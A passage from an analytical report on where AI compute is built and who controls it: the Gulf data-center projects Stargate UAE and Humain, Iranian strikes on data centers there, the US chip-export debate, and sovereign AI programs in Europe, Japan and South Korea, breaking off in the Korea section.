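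OpenAI has cut back its plans for other foreign Stargate sites. The Abu Dhabi campus has stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase, according to *Gulf data-center projects press ahead despite war risks* (2026), the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's Arabic version of a Bloomberg report. OpenAI says it is still making good progress in the Emirates. The name change makes it harder to tell how much of the first gigawatt OpenAI itself will use, though it doesn't in itself affect the hardware.

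Humain is much further from its goals. It plans 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. All the data centers in Saudi Arabia combined had a capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, which was seven times the 2021 figure but less than 8 percent of Humain's 2034 target.

Humain's newer projects were at early stages in the autumn of 2026. At Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea coast, Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt had begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). DataVolt wanted to build faster than usual so that it could export compute from there (Martin, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*, 2026). In Riyadh, Humain was still looking for a contractor in October for a 100-megawatt site that would cost about $1 billion (MEED, *Humain tenders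 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026).

The 84-megawatt plan with Nvidia dates from the same month. It begins in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. Saudi Arabia, like the UAE, would then be supplying land and power for chips that mostly serve an American company.

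Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a technology blog post, describes two loan agreements that Humain signed with the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund on November 8, 2026. They provide up to $293 million for chips that will draw about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve 1 gigawatt. Nexithon infers that Saudi Arabia expects electricity connections, more than chips, to limit its growth. Another explanation is that Humain can build grid connections without Washington's approval but needs licenses to get enough chips to use a gigawatt.

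If each chip needs 3.1 kilowatts, the 600,000 that Humain said it would buy would draw about 1.9 gigawatts, which matches its target for 2030. The figure therefore probably describes several years of purchases rather than one order. Humain's funding is less certain. The Public Investment Fund has told the companies it owns to rely less on the fund, and Humain is trying to raise $2.5 billion from other investors and to list its shares by 2029, when most of the spending will still lie ahead.

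### Iran's attacks

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, a campaign Washington calls Operation Epic Fury. Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf neighbors that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Satellite images in July showed damage at two Amazon sites in Bahrain, after Iran announced that it had fired missiles at both. Six months after the March attacks, Amazon's status page still showed disruption to its cloud services in the region.

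In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The video included a map of the complex's purported location under the words "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people who knew the location, which had not been public, told Reuters that the map was correct. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

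Reuters reported on September 11 that the Emirates were revising the whole project. It cited six unnamed people, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. The first phase would go ahead with some extra protection, but four of the six said the rest would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of one campus. Officials were considering putting some of the buildings underground and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast. The redesign also included interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment and possibly blast-resistant concrete. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to a decision or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

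G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review," which is not quite a denial. The two versions are compatible if G42 was referring to the first phase, which by all accounts is continuing.

Dispersing the data centers would limit the damage from each successful strike, but it would also make the project less attractive for the largest training runs, which matter most in race scenarios. Developers prefer to train a frontier model on chips that sit close together because the chips must exchange data constantly. Linking distant sites is possible but harder. Answering users' questions is much easier to spread out, so a dispersed network would still suit the original aim of serving nearby countries.

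The companies that sell to the project say little has changed. Khazna reported no slowdown in demand, and Nvidia's Ruth Berry said the company's plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Both companies would lose business if customers thought otherwise. An adviser to data-center operators told Bloomberg that some international investors are carrying on almost as before while others wait. Winston Ma, a New York University professor and AI investor, expects Western cloud companies to spread their sites more widely as a hedge. He warns that without long-term commitments from them, the Gulf could end up with expensive buildings and no servers.

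Two-player scenarios do not account for an event like this. Iran, which has no frontier developer, was retaliating against countries that host American forces, and American-owned data centers were within range. It was not trying to win the race or stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did foresee missile strikes on data centers, but as the last resort of a rival that feared another state's AI project. Because Iran's motive was different, the 2026 attacks are weak evidence for that theory of deterrence. They are much better evidence that a state with no stake in AGI can damage AI infrastructure and make a government redesign one of the largest such projects in the world.

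The damage so far hasn't altered the race. Iran hit commercial cloud centers, and Stargate UAE had no running computers at the time. A strike on a full gigawatt of running computers would matter more, though American companies would still have most of their compute in the United States.

The war made the site more dangerous, but it also made it easier for the Emirates to get chips. When the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed the chip rules in July, it cited the country's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury as one of its reasons.

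### The argument in Washington

Supporters of the deals argue that the United States cannot keep AI technology from spreading and should use it to win partners. Amos Hochstein, a former American energy and infrastructure envoy, told a conference in October 2025 that Washington has never managed to restrict technology and should court countries that might otherwise move toward China. He said he would rather work with the Emirates than with Spain because Spain has put equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in its intelligence systems. Soliman argues that if the Gulf runs on American chips and sells computing to its poorer neighbors, those neighbors are more likely to adopt American technology than Chinese.

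The weak point in Hochstein's case is the idea that China could have supplied the Emirates instead. China has far less compute than the United States, so in 2025 it could hardly have equipped a 5-gigawatt campus abroad. The Emirates' agreement to cut their AI ties with China suggests that they knew this, so Washington could probably have held out for stricter terms. The case becomes stronger if Chinese chip production grows, because a country that has built its data centers around one supplier's chips and software is slow to switch.

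A second argument for the deals is Gulf investment. In the Federal Register notice, the Bureau values Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2025), the Emirati ambassador lists data centers, energy systems, chip factories and critical minerals among the targets of that investment. State-backed Gulf investors also hold stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, and the Gulf fund MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals in July 2026.

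Skeptics can answer that American AI companies are short of chips, not money. CNAS found that chip production limits the whole buildout, and while it does, any chip sent to Abu Dhabi is unavailable to a data center in Texas. The Bureau says that the new access comes "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout," but its notice doesn't explain how anyone would check. Supporters can fairly reply that most of the campus's compute is for American companies, which would be buying scarce chips anyway. For them the Gulf mainly adds sites with ample power, and opening a data center a year earlier is worth a lot. This reply is weaker for the chips that G42 buys for itself.

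The main security objection is that chips could leak to China. The Emirates are a trading hub, and the Bureau itself refers to "illicit procurement networks" that might exploit the country's ports and airports. The Bureau answers that it has an export control officer there and works closely with Emirati authorities, and that the Emirates enforce their own export controls. Emptying a guarded data center, whose American tenants would notice, would also be harder than diverting a few hundred chips through a shell company.

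This answer is persuasive for the buildings that American companies run. For G42 and Humain, it depends on unpublished security conditions, and since July G42 no longer goes through a license review for each purchase. A Chinese company could also use the chips without smuggling any hardware by renting time on them under another name, so vetting customers matters at least as much as guards and customs checks. If the rules are as strict as officials say, publishing most of them would do little harm.

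Leopold Aschenbrenner raises a different objection, that the host government could seize the machines or steal the models. The two governments have partly addressed this by reserving the campus for American cloud companies and approved providers, and Washington can stop the supply of new chips if the Emirates misbehave. The expiry date on G42's approval is an example of that leverage. But export controls are most powerful before delivery. Once a country has a gigawatt of chips, refusing to sell it more hurts it slowly, as the installed chips age.

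Aschenbrenner did not discuss the danger of an attack by a neighbor, which has since happened. Opponents can now argue that the United States is placing valuable chips within range of Iranian missiles. Daniel Benaim, who worked on the Arabian Peninsula at the State Department under President Biden, called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had sold themselves as safe havens, and he considers hardening their infrastructure vital. Air defenses and underground data halls partly address the objection, but they reduce the cost advantage that made the Gulf attractive.

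Jensen Huang's departure as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 threw the company into turmoil and intensified the debate. Huang had his own relationships with Gulf leaders. In *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (2026), Hancock asked two analysts what his exit would mean for the region. Soliman thought the existing deals were safe because they rest on agreements between governments, though they would lose their main driver. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honor its contracts, check more carefully how customers use the chips and announce fewer new deals.

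Congress may be a bigger risk to Gulf supply than Nvidia's new management. The upheaval gave lawmakers a new reason to attach several chip-control bills to the annual defense act. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, called for controls. One of the bills, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify where exported chips are, which would address fears of smuggling more directly than a buyer's promise. However, Congress has little direct power over individual sales because the executive branch grants the licenses.

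## Where compute stands, who owns it and who can cut it off

"A country's compute" can mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own, the chips its companies use, or the chips it can cut off. A Google data center in Iowa counts as US compute under all four definitions, but a site in Abu Dhabi or Kuala Lumpur can count toward different countries depending on the definition.

### Four relations

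Territory means the country where the machines are located. In normal times the host government issues building permits, regulates the electricity supply, collects taxes and can inspect the site. In a crisis it can send in the police or turn off the power, and either would take effect within hours.

Whoever owns the compute chooses the tenants, sets the rent and pays for the next generation of chips. In a crisis the owner can end a lease, and its home government may order it to. Ownership is often not clear-cut. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* assigns it informally, because outside investors jointly own some data centers and companies have pledged others as collateral for loans.

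OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use. If they lost access to it in a crisis, they would have only their contracts and any copies of their models they keep elsewhere.

A supplier country can cut off a data center's new chips, parts and software, and the host country, often a different one, can seize the site. In normal times both governments use this power to set conditions. In 2024 the United States began offering approved foreign data centers easier access to chips if they met security standards, and Transformer reported that Washington might also require on-site reviews and commitments from host governments. In a crisis, the host can stop the tenant at once by seizing the site, while a supplier's ban on new chips leaves the old ones running.

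Two governments can have a legal claim on the same data center. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that international law lets a state claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over what its companies do abroad. The United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data stored in other countries. A claim gives a government control only if it can enforce the claim or the company cooperates. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) shows that ownership and location also differ across the wider industry. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain but Switzerland hosts only one, while Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnam hosts four.

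Shares of the world's AI compute also depend on whether one counts by location, ownership or use. About 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in China and 72 percent is in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent. The five developers using the most compute, all American-owned, together used less than half of the world total.

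The two American figures are close only by coincidence, since the five companies own many machines abroad and other companies own some of the compute in the United States. For China, the ownership count leaves out smuggled chips and the two estimates cover different periods, so the gap between 10 and 5 percent does not mean that foreigners own half of the chips in the country.

### Three cases

| | Stargate UAE | Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia | American clouds in Europe |
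|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | UAE | Malaysia, Singapore | European states |
| Owner | Probably G42 | Varies by site | American companies |
| User | OpenAI | Chinese companies | European and other customers |
| Can stop new chips | Washington | Washington | Washington |
| Can shut the site down | UAE | Host government or owner | Host government or American owner |

At Stargate UAE, the Emirates supply the land, the electricity and probably the money for the chips, while OpenAI gets the computing power. In a crisis, the Emirati government could stop OpenAI's work there within minutes and keep the hardware, and Washington could then halt further chip shipments. The Emirates may also help finance OpenAI itself. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region were discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion OpenAI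 financing round.

The law on Gulf data centers is unsettled even in normal times. Marks, in *The Landlord Question*, finds no settled answer to whose law would govern a model that an American company trained in a Saudi data center, or whether Riyadh could refuse if Washington demanded the model's disclosure. He thinks this uncertainty is partly why Gulf sites have attracted few training partnerships.

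A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them in Malaysia or Singapore and use them remotely from Beijing. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the Biden administration's now-defunct rule on AI chip exports, the compute researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that the rule did not cover such remote access. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described Malaysia in 2025 as on track to become the world's third-largest data-center country by 2026.

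In normal times, renting chips gives a Chinese developer most of the benefits of owning them, but in a crisis its position is weaker than OpenAI's in Abu Dhabi. The owner or the host government could cut off its access, as could Washington if the owner were American, and Beijing has no comparable power over any of them.

Nobody has a good figure for how much compute Chinese companies rent this way. In the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean inferred their share from where the data centers are, and Epoch AI's 5 percent for Chinese owners leaves out rented offshore compute.

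Analysts know more about smuggling, which moves the chips onto Chinese territory. Juniewicz compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024–25 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in those two years. If each chip equals one H100, they would raise the Chinese-owned share of world compute from about 5 percent to about 7 percent.

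Renting compute doesn't move chips across a border, so it doesn't appear in customs records. The location checks in the proposed Chip Security Act could flag a chip moved from Malaysia to Shenzhen, but not one that stayed in Malaysia and served a Chinese tenant.

The buyer's own government can also cut off supply. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. China's total could include those chips if they were counted by territory, even though nobody was using them.

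American developers rent space in the same Southeast Asian cities. Lawfare warns that a company that picks a data center in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur on price alone may not know who else is in the building, and could lose far more to intellectual property theft than it saves. It also says that American regulators lack jurisdiction overseas. If Richardson and colleagues are right, that is too sweeping, because Washington has a legal claim wherever the operator is an American company.

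Such operators are common. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 data-center projects outside the United States, worth a total of $360 billion. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, those operated by American companies made up 56 percent of the value, and those operated by companies from the host country made up 19 percent. The figures cover 123 countries, and the researchers found American operators throughout Europe. Data collection ended in 2024, before the Gulf agreements, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the total value, so the American share may be higher.

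In normal times, a European government can regulate an American cloud company's local data center much as it would any other business. In a crisis, Washington could order the company to stop serving a customer. The host government could seize the building, but it would get the chips without the cloud service, which depends on the company's software and engineers. The European Commission describes domestic data centers as essential for European sovereignty, but a site in Frankfurt serves that aim only partly if its operator has to obey American orders.

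### How much compute Stargate UAE would add

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the site will have 253,000 H100-equivalents at 200 megawatts in December 2026 and about 2.02 million at 1 gigawatt in January 2028. Computing capacity would grow eightfold while power grows fivefold, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the full gigawatt at $37.9 billion.

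Epoch AI's median estimate of January 2028 for the full gigawatt now looks early. In its optimistic case, work on eight more buildings began in December 2025 and took a year and a half, as it did for the first two. The median estimate added some months for staggered starts. But according to Telecompaper, mobilization for the next phase was only getting underway in December 2026. At the same building speed, the full gigawatt would not be ready before mid-2028.

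Dean forecasts 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2027, with a leading company using 15 to 20 million of them. The 1-gigawatt cluster would then be 2 percent of the world total, equal to 10 to 13 percent of what the leading company uses.

The simplest assumption is that the planned 5 gigawatts would power five times as many chips of the same kind, or about 10.1 million H100-equivalents. That would be 10 percent of Dean's world total and between half and two-thirds of the leading company's compute. But nobody expects 5 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and the world total will keep growing in the meantime. At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to as much as a quarter of the Emirates' current demand (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

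The latest figure for the world total, about 44 million H100-equivalents, is inferred from a partial count. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that in July 2026 Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 very large sites with about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27 percent of the compute in operation.

| Capacity in Abu Dhabi | H100-equivalents | Share of Dean's world total, end of 2027 | Share of Dean's leading company, end of 2027 | Share of world total, July 2026 |
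|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 253,000 | 0.3% | 1.3–1.7% | 0.6% |
| 1 GW | 2.02 million | 2% | 10–13% | 4.6% |
| 5 GW | 10.1 million | 10% | 51–67% | 23% |

The last column is a fair comparison only for the first row. The other rows compare future chips with a past total, which overstates their relative size. The 44 million may also be too high, because the 60 sites include some still under construction. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. About 20 million had been sold by the end of that year, so growth at the same rate would give about 35 million in July 2026. If the stock keeps tripling each year, it will reach about 180 million by the end of 2027, and the 1-gigawatt cluster will be about 1 percent of it.

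The Emirates' share of the world's compute depends at least as much on whether it is counted by territory, ownership or use as on the estimate of the world total. With Dean's figure, they gain 2 percent by territory. They also gain 2 percent by ownership if G42 buys the chips and stays Emirati, but nothing if Oracle buys them, which Epoch AI considers possible, or if an American company takes over G42. They gain almost nothing by use, because OpenAI is the tenant. *AI 2027* appears to count shares by user, so its method would add the whole cluster to the American side, even though the Emirates could switch all of it off.

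### The argument that a host gains power over its tenant

A country that hosts American compute might use that position to influence American companies or Washington. The argument has four premises:

1. American developers need more electricity and building sites than the United States can provide in time.
2. They therefore put a large part of their compute in a host country.
3. They cannot quickly replace that compute if they lose it.
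4. The host can afford to interrupt it, or at least to threaten to.

If all four hold, the host can demand something in return for keeping the machines running.

Evidence of a shortage of data center sites in the United States grew stronger in 2026. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington (AGSI), cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. In a separate series of polls by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, local opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. Some counties have imposed moratoriums on new data centers, and some state legislatures are considering statewide ones. Days after the November midterm elections, OpenAI promised to change how it builds data centers (Combs 2026, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*).

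The power grid is a second constraint. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* notes that data centers used 4.4 percent of America's annual energy in 2023, a share that forecasters expect to triple by 2028. Imports met 71 percent of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and the White House has since restricted foreign grid equipment. But Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that the United States still connects new data centers to power faster than most countries. American developers are also building power plants beside their data centers to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

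There is less evidence that companies have moved much compute abroad in response. AGSI says Silicon Valley is "exploring" such moves. Marks writes that American developers have already committed most of their training compute through 2027 to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Broadcom, which leaves only marginal training runs for other sites. OpenAI's cuts to its other foreign Stargate plans also suggest that little compute is moving abroad. Cheaper electricity may draw more companies in time. Saudi industrial electricity costs about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, against nearly 9 in the United States, and a Saudi research center estimates that this lowers the lifetime cost of a data center by 30 percent. The research center also projects that AI data centers could use up to 11.6 percent of the kingdom's electricity by 2030. Marks doubts that the state could keep prices so low at that scale.

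How quickly a tenant could replace lost compute depends on what it uses the compute for. Marks argues that a data-center tenant is more tied to its landlord than an oil customer is to its supplier, because its data and customer connections are on the site. But he also calls inference, the work of answering users' requests, "migratory and price sensitive." He is probably right about inference, since a company can copy a model to another site, but it needs chips there, and that capacity is harder to replace.

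Dean's forecast, in which the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, gives a rough measure of that loss. Losing 10 to 13 percent of its compute would set the company back four to six weeks. That would be serious, but shorter than the roughly six months by which the Chinese company trails in *AI 2027*. If one company used all 5 gigawatts and lost them, the setback would be about seven to eleven months, enough to erase such a lead. However, the agreement includes plans for several American tenants, and dispersing the sites would make it harder to lose everything at once.

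The most disputed question is whether the host could bear the consequences of an interruption. Its main difficulty is its dependence on the United States for chips, spare parts and software updates. A host that seized a data center would keep working machines, but if the world's stock of compute triples each year, a country that receives no new chips loses two-thirds of its share within twelve months. The host would also have trouble finding another tenant, because Western companies would stay away and Chinese companies could not supply replacements at that scale.

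A Gulf government's threat to seize American machines is even less credible because doing so would put its American military protection at risk. DGA ASG's *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, notes that the United States has invested heavily in protecting infrastructure in the Gulf, and that data centers there will remain within Iranian range after the fighting ends. Still, the dependence is partly mutual, because American forces use Gulf bases. Brookings warns that if expensive training clusters become concentrated abroad, Washington may have to make new security commitments to defend them. The host country would then gain protection without having to make any threat.

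Defenders of the host-power argument can reply that a host gains leverage once a company has invested. Before construction, the company can choose among many countries, so the host has to offer good terms. Once the company has spent billions on the site, the host can ask for more. Political economists call this the obsolescing bargain, an idea they developed for mines and oil fields. It applies well to data centers that American companies own, such as Microsoft's in the Emirates. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI may have the leverage instead. If G42 paid for the chips, most of the sunk cost is Emirati, and if OpenAI left, the host would have to find other customers for an expensive campus.

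Scarce electricity in the United States is a better source of leverage for the host country, because it makes it harder for an American tenant to leave, whoever owns the chips. A tenant with no spare capacity at home would pay a good deal to avoid even a month's interruption. This leverage lasts only as long as the shortage, which new American power plants would ease.

The host could benefit without seizing anything, by delaying permits for the next building, charging more for electricity, or asking for a larger share of the compute for its own companies. These steps would be much easier to deny or reverse than a seizure, and Washington would find it hard to justify a chip ban in response. CNAS (2025) recommends safeguards to ensure that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia do not overtake America in AI compute. Even 5 gigawatts would leave the Emirates far behind America in compute, but a host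 could win such concessions with much less.

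## Sovereign AI programs in Europe, Japan, South Korea and India

Europe, Japan, South Korea and India are paying for AI that their own companies and institutions would run, whereas the Emirates gain influence by hosting machines that mostly serve American companies. By late 2026 the four had announced tens of billions of dollars for this but had switched on few chips. Most of the chips they plan to buy come from one American company, Nvidia, so it is doubtful that they will get sovereign AI in the strict sense, meaning AI that a state can keep using if a foreign supplier withdraws.

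### Six layers

An AI service depends on energy, chips, data centers, models, applications and law. A government can ask who owns each layer and whether it would keep working if a foreign government or supplier cut off access, and the answers often differ from layer to layer.

Even energy, which looks like the safest layer because power plants are at home, may depend on imported fuel. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) report in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that industrial electricity cost 158 percent more in the EU than in the United States in 2023. They attribute the gap mainly to Europe's reliance on imported fossil fuels.

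Chips are the hardest layer to secure. Installed chips keep working after a cutoff, but their owners can't buy the next generation, so the country's share of the world's compute soon shrinks.

A data center's resilience depends on who operates it, because Washington has less leverage over a German operator than over an American cloud company. Some uses also need a data center nearby. Negele and colleagues point out that real-time robots and vehicles need responses faster than a data center on another continent can deliver them.

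A company that reaches a model over the internet loses access if the developer closes its account. It can keep an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and run it on its own machines. According to *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026), the Tokyo startup Sakana AI made its Japanese-language model Namazu by further training open-weight models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek can switch off Sakana's copies.

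Applications are the programs that a hospital or factory uses directly. A local company may own all of an application's code, but if the application sends each request to an American model, it stops working when that model is unavailable.

Europe's greatest strength is legal. Negele and colleagues describe the EU AI Office's legal power to gather information from frontier AI companies as unique. But this power works best on companies that want to sell in Europe. In *AI 2027*, the EU knows nothing about OpenBrain's best model because the company hasn't released it there.

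The EU's planned AI gigafactories show that a sovereign AI program can own computing infrastructure but be unable to sustain it if the US cuts off supplies. European operators would own the buildings and could own the machines, but the chips will still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). If Washington stopped exports, the sites would run for some years on aging hardware, with no replacements and perhaps no software updates. This still offers more protection than renting from an American cloud company, which could cut off service the same day.

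### Europe: seven sites, mostly unfunded

The European Commission opened bidding on July 30, 2026 for AI gigafactories, which are very large data centers for training and running advanced models. It will support up to seven, which will cost about €30 billion in total. According to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*, the EU and its member states aim to raise just over €10 billion and hope to attract another €20 billion from private investors. When bidding opened, none of the sites existed, and by Stan's count only about €1 billion had been committed.

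The €30 billion is worth about $34 billion at the exchange rate in BNN Bloomberg's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), slightly less than the $37.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE. At Stargate UAE's cost per chip, the whole European program would buy about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 260,000 per site. Each gigafactory would be about as powerful as the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi. All seven would have about a tenth of the compute that the *AI 2027* supplement forecasts one leading company will use at the end of 2027. The €1 billion already committed would buy about 60,000 H100-equivalents.

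Permits could delay the sites by years. Negele and colleagues put the average approval time for a new European data center at about 48 months, so a developer that applied in July 2026 would get its permit around mid-2030. Bidders can avoid much of this delay by choosing sites that already have permits and a grid connection.

Europe already runs public supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) lists JUPITER, in Germany, among the ten most powerful in the world. A second machine of its class, Alice Recoque, should follow in 2027. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100, which scientists in many fields share. It is large for a scientific machine but small for an AI cluster, with less than a tenth of the compute planned for Abu Dhabi's first phase.

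Private projects may add more than the gigafactories. France alone has announced €109 billion of AI infrastructure investment, including tens of billions from the United Arab Emirates. But Negele and colleagues doubt that Europe will catch up. The EU wants to triple its data-center capacity in five to seven years, while the United States may triple its own in the four years from 2023 to 2027.

### How ready Europe is for AGI

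Negele and colleagues wrote the most detailed assessment of Europe's position. RAND Europe, a research institute, published it in December 2025, and the authors reissued it with the same content in May 2026. They reviewed about 300 papers, official reports and industry analyses between July and November 2025, until further searches turned up little new. They assessed how well European governments follow frontier AI, how strong Europe's position in the AI supply chain is, and whether its policies would hold up if AGI came quickly. They consider AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, possibly earlier, and conclude that Europe isn't ready for it.

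One estimate is that European models trail the best American and Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months. It is based on a single company's model, Mistral's Magistral Medium. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 disciplines, Magistral Medium scored 75.3 percent, compared with 85.1 percent for DeepSeek V3.1 and 88 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. It also cost more than DeepSeek's model, at $2 to $5 per million tokens (word fragments) compared with $0.50 to $2.

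A lag in months is easy to understand but imprecise, because it measures how long ago the leaders had similar scores, which depends on the test. MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions, which reveal little about whether a model can work alone for a day on a software project. The estimate also covers only models that the public could use in 2025. The gap to a company's unreleased models, which are central to the plot of *AI 2027*, would be larger.

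Negele and colleagues expect the lag to grow. Mistral's revenue was about $30 million in 2024, while OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $10 billion by June 2025. A company with so much less revenue can't keep matching its rival's training runs unless somebody else pays. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025, which helps but is small next to OpenAI's spending. Negele and colleagues also expect leading models to take over part of AI research, which would speed up the leaders first.

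The paper reports that the EU hosts nearly 5 percent of the world's AI computing performance, compared with about 75 percent in the United States and 14 percent in China. The underlying data cover only 10 to 20 percent of AI supercomputers and overrepresent government machines. Because several of Europe's largest AI computers are public, 5 percent may be too high. The figure is also based on where machines are located, so it would include American-owned machines in Ireland or Germany.

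EU governments also have less AI expertise than Britain's. Britain started its AI Security Institute, which tests leading American models, with £100 million. The EU AI Office started with €46 million, less than half as much, although it covers far more people and has stronger legal powers. Defense and national security are outside its mandate and remain with the member states, and Germany has no equivalent of the British institute. The paper argues that this gap is easier to close than the others because Europe already has the experts and needs only to hire them into government.

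Their main recommendation is only that the Commission president order a report on preparing for AGI, modeled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. If AGI arrives in the late 2020s, a year spent on a report would use up much of the time left to prepare.

### Japan: a model for robots

Japan's largest program is Noetra, a company that started full-scale work in July 2026. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda lead it, and 44 companies and organizations have invested, most of them manufacturers, banks and insurers. The government will contribute up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that 387.3 billion yen of this is for fiscal 2026 and that the rest depends on Noetra's progress. This condition lets the government stop funding the project if it is failing, which is harder to do with a half-built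 data center.

Noetra plans to build models in three steps, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). It will first develop a reasoning model with strong Japanese, in phases from the fiscal year ending in March 2027. By fiscal 2028 it wants a model that handles text, images, video and sound together, and by fiscal 2030 one that represents physical properties well enough to guide machines in the real world.

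Noetra will begin on machines that Japanese providers already operate, and its own cluster comes late in this schedule. The planned cluster has about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Noetra plans to start building it in April 2027 and operating it in June 2028. Even if each Rubin chip did the work of ten H100s, the cluster would equal only 275,000 H100s. That is about the computing capacity of Abu Dhabi's first 200 megawatts, and it would arrive roughly a year and a half later.

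蕃新聞's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, places the chips in Sakai, near Osaka. SoftBank bought part of a former Sharp display factory there in 2025 to convert into a data center. SoftBank is also a partner in Stargate UAE, so it is helping to build both Japan's alternative to American AI and OpenAI's largest foreign site. This suggests that SoftBank regards Noetra more as an addition to American AI than as a replacement for it. The two projects don't necessarily conflict, since Noetra's robots would hardly compete with ChatGPT.

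Sakana AI, one of Noetra's investors, is also training its own model. EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026) describes it as the company's first model built from scratch. A smaller version, due in 2027, is meant to run on a customer's own computers, so a factory or ministry could keep using it if its internet connection or a foreign supplier failed. A larger version is due later.

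Japan is also working on chips, which the other three programs mostly leave to Nvidia. Rapidus, a state-backed company founded in 2022, is building a factory in Hokkaido to make 2-nanometer chips, among the most advanced in the world. It made its first working 2-nanometer transistors in July 2025 and aims to reach mass production in 2027. Even if Rapidus succeeds, its chips would not be fully domestic, because it uses technology from IBM and lithography machines from ASML. It would also need customers with competitive AI chip designs, and Noetra has chosen Nvidia's designs.

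### South Korea: a contest that the frontier overtook

South Korea has tried hardest to measure its progress against the frontier. In June 2025 the government began a contest to build national foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other developers can adapt. The winners were supposed to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, reports that by September 2026 the ministry in charge was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation.

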